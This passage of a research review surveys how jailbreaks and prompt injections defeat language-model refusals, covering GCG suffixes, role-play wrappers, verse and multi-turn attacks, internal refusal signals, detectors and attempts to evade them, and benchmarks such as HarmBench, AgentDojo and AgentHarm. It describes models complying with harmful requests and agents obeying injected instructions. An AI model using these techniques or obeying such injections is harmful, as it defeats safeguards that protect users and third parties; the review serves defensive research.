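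| Predictor | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

Suffix push raises the odds of success on every model, while high refusal connectivity lowers them on three of the four. Orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, which is positive on some models and negative on others. The three quantities and their interactions account for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen, but only 19% on Llama 3.2, the smallest model and one of the hardest to attack. Similarity in meaning between the prompt a suffix was made for and the new prompt predicted little. Some suffixes failed on the prompt they were made for but worked on others, so GCG seems to find strings that suppress refusal in general more than strings that fit a particular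 request.

Suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 also transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama 3.2, where too few attacks succeeded for the regression to find any significant effect. An attacker targeting a closed model might therefore do better to optimise suffixes on a resistant open model, although a comparison of two small models is weak evidence for this.

Using the predictors improved the attack only slightly. Ball and colleagues added a reward for suffix push to GCG's objective and tested it on Llama 3.2 with 20 prompts. At the best setting, the share of prompt–suffix pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, and weighting the reward too heavily made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. When they reworded prompts to change their refusal connectivity, attack success changed in the expected direction, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Suffix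 push is more useful for explaining why a suffix worked than for predicting whether an untested one will, because measuring it requires running the target model on the prompt with the suffix attached.

### What role-play changes

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied what happens inside the model when role-play overcomes a refusal. They used four models from three families (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B) and harmful requests from two benchmarks. For each request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammar and output format. They then placed both in four role-play wrappers, which presented the request as academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or historical case analysis. The wrappers left the harmful request visible.

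Wrapping the harmful requests in role-play lowered refusal rates from between 41% and 99% to averages between 0% and 10%, depending on the model and benchmark.

The matched pairs made it possible to measure how strongly the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones, first for plain requests, giving a difference r, and then for wrapped requests, giving a difference δ. Their projection score compares the two:

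ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means that role-play leaves the original distinction at full strength, and 0 means that none of it remains along the original direction. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, with r = (4, 0) and δ = (1, 1), the score would be 4/16, or 0.25. It is low because δ is shorter than r and points partly in another direction.

Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the score over the words of the request and over the markers where the reply begins. For requests that the model refused when plain but stopped refusing under role-play, the score in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. The distinction between harmful and harmless was therefore still largely intact at the request but weak at the start of the reply, and they call this weakening "safety-relay attenuation". When the model kept refusing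 despite the role-play, the score at the start of the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

One flaw in the comparison is that the plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models included a short system message and the wrapped ones didn't. Gemma's format doesn't allow system messages, so its two conditions matched, and it showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11. The pattern also doesn't show how the information gets lost, because the markers come after the whole wrapper and the request comes after only part of it.

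To test whether the change at the start of the reply matters, the researchers reversed it. They left the prompt alone and added the lost part of the difference, r − δ, to the activations at those markers. At the best settings, the models went back to refusing 100% of the requests. Removing the distinction from plain requests had the opposite effect. At one setting, the models stopped refusing up to 97% of the requests they had previously refused. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same requests to calculate the change and to test it.

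A more careful experiment on held-out requests tested every combination of the wrappers' three parts: the assigned persona, the fictional scenario, and the task with its rules and output instructions. Adding the output instructions to a scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 54 percentage points on average, and adding the scenario to the output instructions raised it by 38. Adding the persona to the other two raised it by only 12. This is consistent with competing objectives, since a refusal directly breaks rules about the task and the form of the answer.

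Again with the prompt unchanged, shifting the activations back towards their average without one of these parts cut harmful answers on the held-back requests in all four models when there was no persona, by between 11 and 72 points. The effect was less consistent with a persona. Undoing the effect of the scenario also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts, by 34 points on Llama and 87 on Gemma. In these cases, the intervention made the models refuse again but didn't restore their ability to tell which requests to refuse.

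In Llama, much of the scenario's effect passed through three attention heads in one layer. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 56 points, while replacing the outputs of random groups of heads didn't have the same effect. The researchers did this detailed search in only one model, so other models may use different heads.

### Recognising harm without refusing

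Suffixes and role-play can both leave a model able to recognise harm while weakening its refusal, but the evidence for this differs. For suffixes, part of the result follows from how attention works. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix placed after the request cannot change the activations over the request. The attack has to act on later tokens, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found it acting on the closing markers. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases a defence on the unchanged activations.

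A role-play wrapper can also put text before the request, which can change how the model processes the harmful words. This could have erased the distinction between harmful and harmless, so it is informative that the distinction survived in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests.

Hu and colleagues traced where the refusal signal forms. They paired harmful questions with harmless ones that differed in a key word, such as "bomb" and "cake", and copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one to see which would make the model refuse. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens immediately after the harmful word, and it weakened over the rest of the prompt. The refusal signal at the end of the prompt is thus a weakened version of an earlier one, which may be why so many different attacks can suppress it.

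*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) gives the most direct comparison across kinds of attack. It measured the refusal direction under six jailbreak methods, including GCG, hand-written prompts and PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites an attack on another. All six suppressed it substantially, by up to 83%. Together with the role-play results, this suggests that gibberish and ordinary language often suppress the same internal signal, though they may do so by different mechanisms. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison, the hand-written instruction drew much less attention than GCG suffixes, and they did not establish how hijacking relates to the refusal direction.

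Not every attack fits this account. Hu and colleagues point out that a model that can't decode a request in Base64 may never recognise the request as harmful. In that case, the attack has no recognition to disconnect from refusal.

Some of the evidence about finer mechanisms is also very limited. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin et al., 2026) maps how features inside Llama-2-7B influence one another. Its main experiment used 30 attack prompts, of which only four succeeded. Success was not significantly related to the number of suppressed features, but it correlated at 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72) with how much the attack rerouted the computation. Switching off the three most important features in each successful attack stopped none of them. Jailbreaks may work through many features at once, or the method may have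 picked the wrong three, and four cases are too few to tell which.

### Evidence from agents

An injection that asks an agent to send an ordinary email contains nothing recognisably harmful, so the refusal direction may be irrelevant. The model has to distinguish an instruction from data that merely contains one. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, looked for this distinction in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the models identical commands, sometimes to carry out and sometimes to summarise, with and without quotation marks, and trained a classifier on the activations to tell the two uses apart. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was about 0.92 on both models, even after the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and the correct label. A classifier that saw only features such as length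 and punctuation scored 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The model's activations therefore hold the information it needs to resist an injection, but the model may not use it. Yu and colleagues calculated a role direction, the average difference between the activations for instructions and for data, and tested in which layers it affects Qwen's choice of tool. They took pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and copied only the component of the activations along this direction from the first to the second. In layers 8 to 16, where the classifier could already detect the role, this never changed the tool. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the tool in 82% to 98% of cases. Copying everything except that component changed the tool in only 4% to 7% of cases.

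The experiment has a weakness that the paper partly acknowledges. Both requests came from the user, so the copying changed which tool the model should use, not whether the text was an instruction. The experiment shows that late layers are sensitive to this direction, but not that the agent obeys an injection because it mistakes data for an instruction.

Yu and colleagues also worked with actual injections in AgentDojo. They paired runs in which the agent obeyed an injection with runs on the same task in which it resisted, and swapped the activations at the last token before the agent's next action. Inserting activations from obedient runs made 65% of the resistant runs carry out the attack, and the reverse swap reduced attack success in the obedient runs to 15%. Because the swap replaces the whole activation, it locates the decision in the late layers but doesn't identify what the decision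 depends on. Subtracting part of a learned direction instead made attacks succeed less often, but directions learned from one source of text worked poorly on another. None of the attacks were adapted to these edits.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also reports that agents' activations reveal exposure to an injection, and that a model may represent a risk, or even state it, and still make the unsafe tool call. This resembles the separation of recognition and refusal in chat models. But the evidence comes from few studies, and those that measured effects on behaviour used open models with under 10 billion parameters. None of the suffix or role-play experiments inside chat models tested tool calls, so they can't show that hijacking or safety-relay attenuation explains an agent's harmful action.

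### Training several ways to refuse

If suppressing one direction disables refusal, a natural defence is to give the model several independent refusal directions. Coalson and Hong describe current models as "fail-open", because the failure of one part lets the harmful answer through. Their alternative, fail-closed alignment, works in rounds. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal, erases it along with those from earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without any of them. The training also penalises the model for departing from its original answers to harmless requests. They ran ten rounds on each of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

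The six jailbreak methods succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against the fail-closed models, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% against models trained to resist in four other ways. The most resistant of those four, trained to withstand disturbances to their activations, had a success rate 0.44 percentage points higher than the fail-closed models, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). But the fail-closed models answered more harmless requests, 88.5% on average compared with 77.6%.

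Some individual results were weaker than the averages. After the training, FlipAttack, which disguises a request by changing the word order, still worked on Gemma2-9B 21.5% of the time. Llama2-7B answered only 46% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 72% before the training.

Coalson and Hong also checked whether the extra directions provide real redundancy. Erasing all ten from the trained Llama3-8B raised attack success from 0% to only 1%. The same test raised it to 97% in a comparison model, where each round of training had erased only the newest direction. The robustness therefore came from erasing all the earlier directions in every round, as the theory predicts. But five of the ten directions barely became active on harmful prompts, and the model could still refuse with all ten erased, so some of its refusal must depend on something these directions don't capture.

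The researchers ran GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN (which searches for readable attacks) directly against the trained models, a harder test than replaying old attacks. But they kept the attacks' standard objectives, so an attacker who tries to suppress several directions at once might do better.

### Detectors that read the model's internals

Another way to use these findings is to monitor a model's activations for signs of harmful intent, without changing the model. Hu and colleagues' detector, SALO, finds the strongest local pattern anywhere in the prompt, using activations from a range of middle layers. The reasoning is that a suffix can weaken the refusal signal at the end of the prompt but can't erase the pattern that formed at the request. They trained SALO on about 5,500 ordinary prompts, leaving out known jailbreaks, and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set each detector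 to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

The table gives the lowest and highest share of attacks that each detector caught across the three models. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes a compliant opening into the model's reply.

| Detector | What it reads | GCG | AutoDAN (readable attacks) | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
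| Perplexity filter | How improbable the text is | 100% | 0–67% | 0–44% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 18–76% | 2–76% | 0–12% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 64–83% | 32–99% | 68–97% |
| SALO | Activations across layers and tokens | 85–97% | 99–100% | 99% |

The perplexity filter caught every gibberish suffix but, on Mistral, none of the readable attacks. SALO performed more evenly across the two kinds of attack, which supports the idea that both leave a trace of the harmful request inside the model. Hu and colleagues also optimised GCG suffixes to evade SALO. It still caught 84% of them, and only 7% of these attacks obtained harmful content. Optimising for evasion often garbled the request so badly that the model answered a different question. But this attack prioritised evading SALO over obtaining harmful content, so one that balanced the two better might do more damage.

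GradSafe instead calculates the gradient that would train the model to give a compliant opening to the prompt, and compares it with the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. When they scored three user messages at a time, GradSafe distinguished these from harmless conversations generated by a language model with an AUC of 0.98, but from 2,000 real conversations with an AUC of only 0.76. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the generated conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. The researchers kept some jailbreak templates in the real sample because they are part of normal traffic, so a few of those alarms may have been justified.

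Giving the detector more of the conversation made it worse. The AUC was 0.81 when it scored each message separately and 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together, probably because harmless text diluted the signal. Sheta and colleagues also generated conversations with Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocuous questions and escalates gradually. For the 149 successful attacks, the AUC was 0.50 with single messages and 0.31 with three at a time. An AUC of 0.31 means the detector usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary chats. The harmful content in these attacks appears in the model's replies, but the detector scored only the user's messages. On Qwen2.5-7B, even the human-written attacks were hard to detect, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.59.

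Those results concern gradients. A detector that reads activations may hold up better in a long conversation, but Hu and colleagues' tests don't show whether it does, because they used single requests and trained SALO on prompts of at most 400 tokens. An agent's context can grow far longer as it fills with tool output.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compared several internal signals on successful and failed injections, using the same 1,000 harmless prompts as controls. Attention-based signals were better at separating successful attacks from the harmless prompts, while probes for whether the model had recognised an injection were often better at separating failed ones. A monitor that uses these probes may therefore be most reliable on attacks that the agent would have resisted anyway.

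## Controlled tests on chat models

Experiments on a model's internals can explain how an attack works, but researchers use controlled tests to measure how often it succeeds. Each test uses a fixed list of forbidden requests, an attack that rewrites or extends each request, a target model, and a judge that marks each reply as a success or a failure. With a chat model, the harm lies in the reply itself, so there is no action to check, such as a sent email, and the result depends heavily on the judge.

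### HarmBench

By early 2024, papers on automated jailbreaks used at least nine different set-ups, and few of them overlapped. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, proposed a common one. They wrote 510 forbidden requests, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image. For a request y, the attack produces N test prompts x₁ to x_N. The target model f answers each one, always choosing the most probable next token and stopping after 512 tokens. A classifier c then marks each reply 1 if it carries out the request and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate is

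ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Earlier papers used different reply lengths. Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under the older scoring method, which looks for refusal phrases.

Results also depend on which requests are tested. Many papers use AdvBench, the list that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, but Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 distinct behaviours in it. One of them also spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several lists. The search turned up answers to half of the AdvBench sample, so a model that complies with those requests gives an attacker little that they couldn't find anyway. It turned up none for the sample from HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with a supporting document, and these were easier to get past the models' refusals.

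The main experiment ran 18 attacks on 33 models. The table shows results on the 200 standard requests, which need no accompanying document or image. The transferred GCG suffixes came from Llama 2 and Vicuna models, and the transferred TAP prompts came from GPT-4. A dash means that GCG couldn't run because the model's weights are secret.

| Target | GCG, direct | GCG, transferred | TAP, direct | TAP, transferred | Human-written templates | Plain request |
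|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.5% | 16.8% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 87.0% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 79.4% | 46.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | – | 55.8% | 46.7% | 60.3% | 2.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | – | 14.0% | 43.7% | 66.8% | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | – | 21.0% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude 2 | – | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Llama 2, the gradient attack succeeded far more often than the readable ones. The readable attacks did better on the two GPT-4 models, but the transferred TAP prompts had been refined by searching against GPT-4, whereas the GCG suffixes came from unrelated open models. TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo, 81.9% to 21.0%, therefore reflects that access more than any inherent strength of readable text. The access is still a practical advantage for the readable attacks.

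The figures for human-written templates are averages over all test prompts, so a weak template counts as much as a strong one. A person who tried every template on each request would do better than the average. Even so, GPT-3.5 Turbo's result is odd, because it answered 35.0% of the requests when asked plainly and 2.7% when the same requests came inside a jailbreak template. These templates had circulated publicly, and OpenAI may have trained the model to refuse them, though Mazeika and colleagues didn't test this. Claude 2's low rates reflect both the model and the filters in Anthropic's interface, which the researchers couldn't switch off.

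A model can also look safe because of the attack used to test it. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B against GCG suffixes, updating the suffixes during training. Direct GCG then succeeded on none of the standard requests, but TAP succeeded on 76.5%.

### How judges go wrong

The simplest judge searches the reply for phrases typical of a refusal, such as an apology, and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on about 600 replies. The phrase search matched the human labels 70% of the time, a GPT-4 judge 88%, and their own classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, 93%. On random harmless paragraphs, the phrase search was right only 28% of the time, presumably because such paragraphs rarely contain an apology.

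Judges also differ in how they define success. Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt to carry out the request as a success, including code that doesn't run, because they want to measure a model's willingness separately from its skill. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts replies that people labelled "partially successful" as successes. Zhu and colleagues, who accepted only complete and realistic answers, would presumably have rejected many of these.

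A judge that agrees closely with people on one set of replies may not do so on another. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested four judges on replies from ten experiments, including four where the automated labels already looked doubtful. HarmBench's classifier did best, but it agreed with human labels on only 82% of the replies. Its Cohen's κ was 0.64, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

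Some grading errors make attacks look weaker than they are. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated panel of three evaluators with human labels on 600 replies. The panel wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that weren't jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. In biology, it missed a third of the jailbreaks. At the overall error rates, an attack that works half the time would score about 39%.

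*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much larger errors in the other direction. The researchers ran five attack methods, including GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that a judge called StrongREJECT had rated harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Averaging several judges didn't help much, because they often made the same mistakes.

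The coin-flip accuracy comes from a sample of replies that one judge had already marked as successful attacks. That sample leaves out the plain refusals that most judges get right, so accuracy over a whole test would be higher. The 22% is harder to dismiss because it concerns exactly the replies that a test would have counted as successes.

False alarms distort the results most when an attacker generates many replies. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. Given 100 harmless replies to the same request, it will flag at least one 87% of the time, and the test will record a jailbreak that never happened. Best-of-N can submit up to 10,000 variations of one request. In one of the paper's comparisons, it had the highest raw success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share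 of flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

Attacks that optimise for a judge's score, such as Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG, may be harder still to evaluate. On replies that this attack drew from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, against 0.64 on replies from ordinary GCG. Both values are poor, so the gains reported for this kind of search deserve a human check.

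### GCG tested again

Tan and colleagues re-ran GCG in 2025 on three open models of very different sizes. They used AdvBench and a list of requests for harmful code written by GPT-4o, and repeated each attack ten times. For the two smaller models, they scored the results by searching for refusal phrases and by using GPT-4o as a judge. The phrase search did not work on GPT-OSS-20B because the model's "thinking" text rarely contains the usual refusal phrases.

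| Requests | Judge | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | No refusal phrase | 93.3% | 68.7% | – |
| AdvBench | GPT-4o | 62.6% | 39.9% | 4.0% |
| Harmful code | No refusal phrase | 92.7% | 80.6% | – |
| Harmful code | GPT-4o | 66.1% | 63.4% | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, the attack success rate for both small models is about 30 percentage points lower when GPT-4o judges the responses than when a phrase search does. An improvement measured by one judge can also be absent under the other. Tan and colleagues tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to avoid getting stuck. At its better setting, the success rate on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 68.7% to 73.6% by the phrase search, but went from 39.9% to 37.8% by GPT-4o's verdicts, a difference within the variation between runs.

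The fall from 62.6% to 4.0% across the three models is harder to explain. Tan and colleagues attribute it to model size, but the models come from three developers (Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI) and also differ in other ways, including their safety training. HarmBench offers a cleaner comparison because it tests different sizes within the same model family. Direct GCG succeeded on 34.5% of the standard requests with Llama 2 7B, 28.0% with the 13B model and 36.0% with the 70B model. Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within any of six model families, but large differences between families. Their finding covers models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out an effect of size among much smaller ones.

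The small search budget may also have lowered the success rate. Tan and colleagues tried 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 evaluations, about a thirteenth of the 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. They say they kept the runs short to make them feasible. A short search probably reduces success most on a model where good suffixes are rare, so the 4.0% is best read as what a small-budget attack achieves on GPT-OSS-20B.

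The rate on that model is three times higher for harmful code than for AdvBench. Neither size nor budget explains the difference, since the model and the search were the same. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model has more trouble recognising harmful intent in a coding task, which would point to safety training and the requests it covered. Training therefore seems a likelier cause of the decline than size, perhaps with the short search magnifying its effect, although HarmBench's comparison does not rule out an effect of size below 7 billion parameters.

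Published GCG success rates vary widely even for the same model and requests. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists the figures for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench: 88% in Zou and colleagues' original paper, 68%, 43% and 33% in three papers from 2024, and 23.7% in a 2025 paper by Paulus and colleagues. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis attribute the spread mainly to randomness in the search. Randomness seems unlikely to explain so wide a spread, because the standard deviation in Tan and colleagues' GCG tests was only about 2 to 5 points. Differences in judges, search budgets and system messages could plausibly produce much larger gaps, as Llama 2's default system message did in Arditi and colleagues' tests.

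### Requests in verse

Recent tests of semantic framing often change one feature of the wording and try the change on many models. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put harmful requests into verse and sent each poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine providers. Three open models judged the replies by majority vote, and people labelled 600 of them as a check.

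The first experiment used 20 poems that the researchers wrote by hand in English and Italian. The poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, ranging from 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0% on GPT-5 nano. Each poem accounts for five percentage points, so GPT-5's 10% means two poems succeeded. The researchers curated the poems and report no prose versions of them, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 62% is due to the verse.

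The second experiment is better evidence. The researchers took 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and told DeepSeek-R1 to turn each into a poem, keeping the meaning and adding nothing harmful. They compared the poems with the originals.

| Provider | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
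| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All nine providers | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The effect ranged from 62 points on DeepSeek's models to 3 on Anthropic's, although the title calls the method universal, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose. Mismatched generalisation would explain the pattern if some developers' safety training covered unusual styles better than others' did. It would also fit the results within the GPT-5 family, where the smallest model was the most resistant, as GPT-3.5 had been to Base64. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to identify the request behind a metaphor.

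They acknowledge that they can't tell which feature of a poem makes the attack succeed. Poems use metaphor and indirect language, and a request may get through simply because an image hides its subject. They call their success rates a likely lower bound because they scored conservatively. That is doubtful, since their definition of an unsafe reply includes "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request", which a judge looking for usable instructions would not accept as sufficient.

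### Attacks over several turns

In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of the 15 models or configurations and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies by taking on a persona, recasting a refused request or escalating gradually.

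| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Most models did worse over several turns, sometimes by a wide margin, but Amazon's three Nova models did much better. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn attack success rate. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of tactic. Averaged across all the models, the success rates of the five main tactics ranged only from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, while the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart within each tactic.

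The two columns don't isolate the effect of extra turns, because the tests differed in more than length. Cisco's team deliberately included single prompts that were known to work well, which may be why the Nova models look so weak in the first column. Wolf and colleagues' theorem left open whether spreading a request over a conversation helps the attacker, and testing that would require giving the same content as a single prompt and over several turns. The margins of error are probably too narrow for the multi-turn rates, because the data contain about 4.8 attacks per conversation and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's records without judging the replies again.

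An earlier Cisco study, which Cybersecurity Dive dates to November 2025, covered eight open-weight models. According to DIGIT, multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates and reached 92.78% on Mistral Large-2. Both studies show that a low single-prompt rate does not guarantee a low rate in a longer conversation, although the Nova results show that the multi-turn rate can also be lower than the single-turn rate.

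### Comparing rates across studies

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own accurately. For example, a drug's two-year survival rate being higher than another drug's three-year rate doesn't show that the first drug is better. The same problem arises when comparing jailbreak studies if one reports the success rate of a single attempt and another reports the best of many.

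Suppose each attempt on model A has a 10% chance of success, whatever the request, while model B always answers a tenth of the requests and never answers the rest. With one attempt per request, both models score 10%. With 50 attempts, A scores over 99% and B still scores 10%. In an experiment with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, barely changed the average chance of success per attempt except at the highest values. But it greatly changed how that chance was distributed over the requests, which determines the success rate when each request is tried many times.

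Comparisons within one study avoid much of this. The poetry study's rise from 8% to 43% comes from the same requests, models and judges, so judge bias could explain it only if the judges treated verse differently from prose. The rates themselves are harder to compare across studies. MLCommons's own tests found a rate of 20% for its plain prompts, compared with 8% in the poetry study, and Bisconti and colleagues warn that the two sets of judges may not apply the same standard.

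GPT-OSS-20B was tested in both the poetry study and Tan and colleagues' GCG study. Handwritten poems succeeded on it 65% of the time, converted poems 23%, and GCG on AdvBench 4%. Using these rates to rank verse above gradient-optimised suffixes would be misleading, because the two studies used different requests and different judges of harm, and GCG ran on a small fraction of its usual budget. Even the two poetry figures, which came from the same researchers and judges, differ by 42 points.

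## Controlled tests on agents that use tools

Tests on agents can rely less on someone's judgement of the replies, because an agent's actions leave traces. Researchers run the agent in a simulated environment, then check whether it sent the email, made the bank transfer or deleted the file. Two influential benchmarks from 2024 are AgentDojo, which covers indirect prompt injection, and AgentHarm, which covers harmful requests from the user.

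### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four environments: an office suite with email, calendar and files (called Workspace), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The environments contain 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a colleague a phishing link. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

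Each environment stores its data (an inbox, a calendar, an account balance) in a form that the agent's tools can read and change. A stranger could plausibly write to some parts of the environment, such as the body of an incoming email or the text of a web page. The test puts the attack text there, gives the agent the user's task and lets it work until it finishes. A short program written for the attacker's specific goal then inspects the environment to check whether the attack succeeded, for example by looking for a payment to the attacker. Another program checks whether the agent completed the user's task.

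Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over a judge that reads the same text. The test could then give wrong results on the strongest attacks.

The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task with no attack present, how often it does so under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. The last figure can mislead without the others, because an agent that can't make a bank transfer will also fail to make one for an attacker. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed.

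The main attack in those tests was a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. It worked on GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases. Adding the correct names of the user and the model raised this to only 47.7%, but addressing the wrong user cut it to 23.2%. The success rate reached 92% in the Slack environment, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return. The attack never achieved one travel goal, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. The agent often did only one of the two, which counted as a failure.

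Those rates are out of date. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, tried a fixed injection on all 629 cases with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and it never worked. But when a language model trained to attack them wrote a new injection for each case, a single try succeeded 41.7% of the time on Luna and 10.4% on Terra. The benchmark is still in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four environments.

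### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 hand-written harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Vaguer versions, and versions with a hint about which tool to use first, bring the total to 440. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a false passport. The tools are fake and return prepared text, so the agent contacts nobody.

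For the passport task, ordinary code checks whether the agent called the right tools, called them in the right order and wrote to the forger's address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. An agent that gets everything right except the address earns partial credit. The harm score is therefore an average of partial marks and isn't comparable with AgentDojo's success rate.

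Every harmful task also has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. The harmless tasks measure how well the agent does this kind of work when it has no reason to refuse.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refused | Harm score, jailbreak template | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
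| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |

The jailbreak template, developed for chatbots, is readable text that sets rules for how the model must answer. Andriushchenko and colleagues changed it slightly to mention tool calls, tuned it mainly on one practice task and used the same text on every model. Little of the attack was therefore specific to agents. Mistral Large 2 refused almost nothing even without the template.

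The jailbroken agents also stayed competent. On the tasks it didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% with the jailbreak template and 82% on the harmless versions. By contrast, when Zhu and colleagues ran GCG on chat models, answers that began by complying were often useless.

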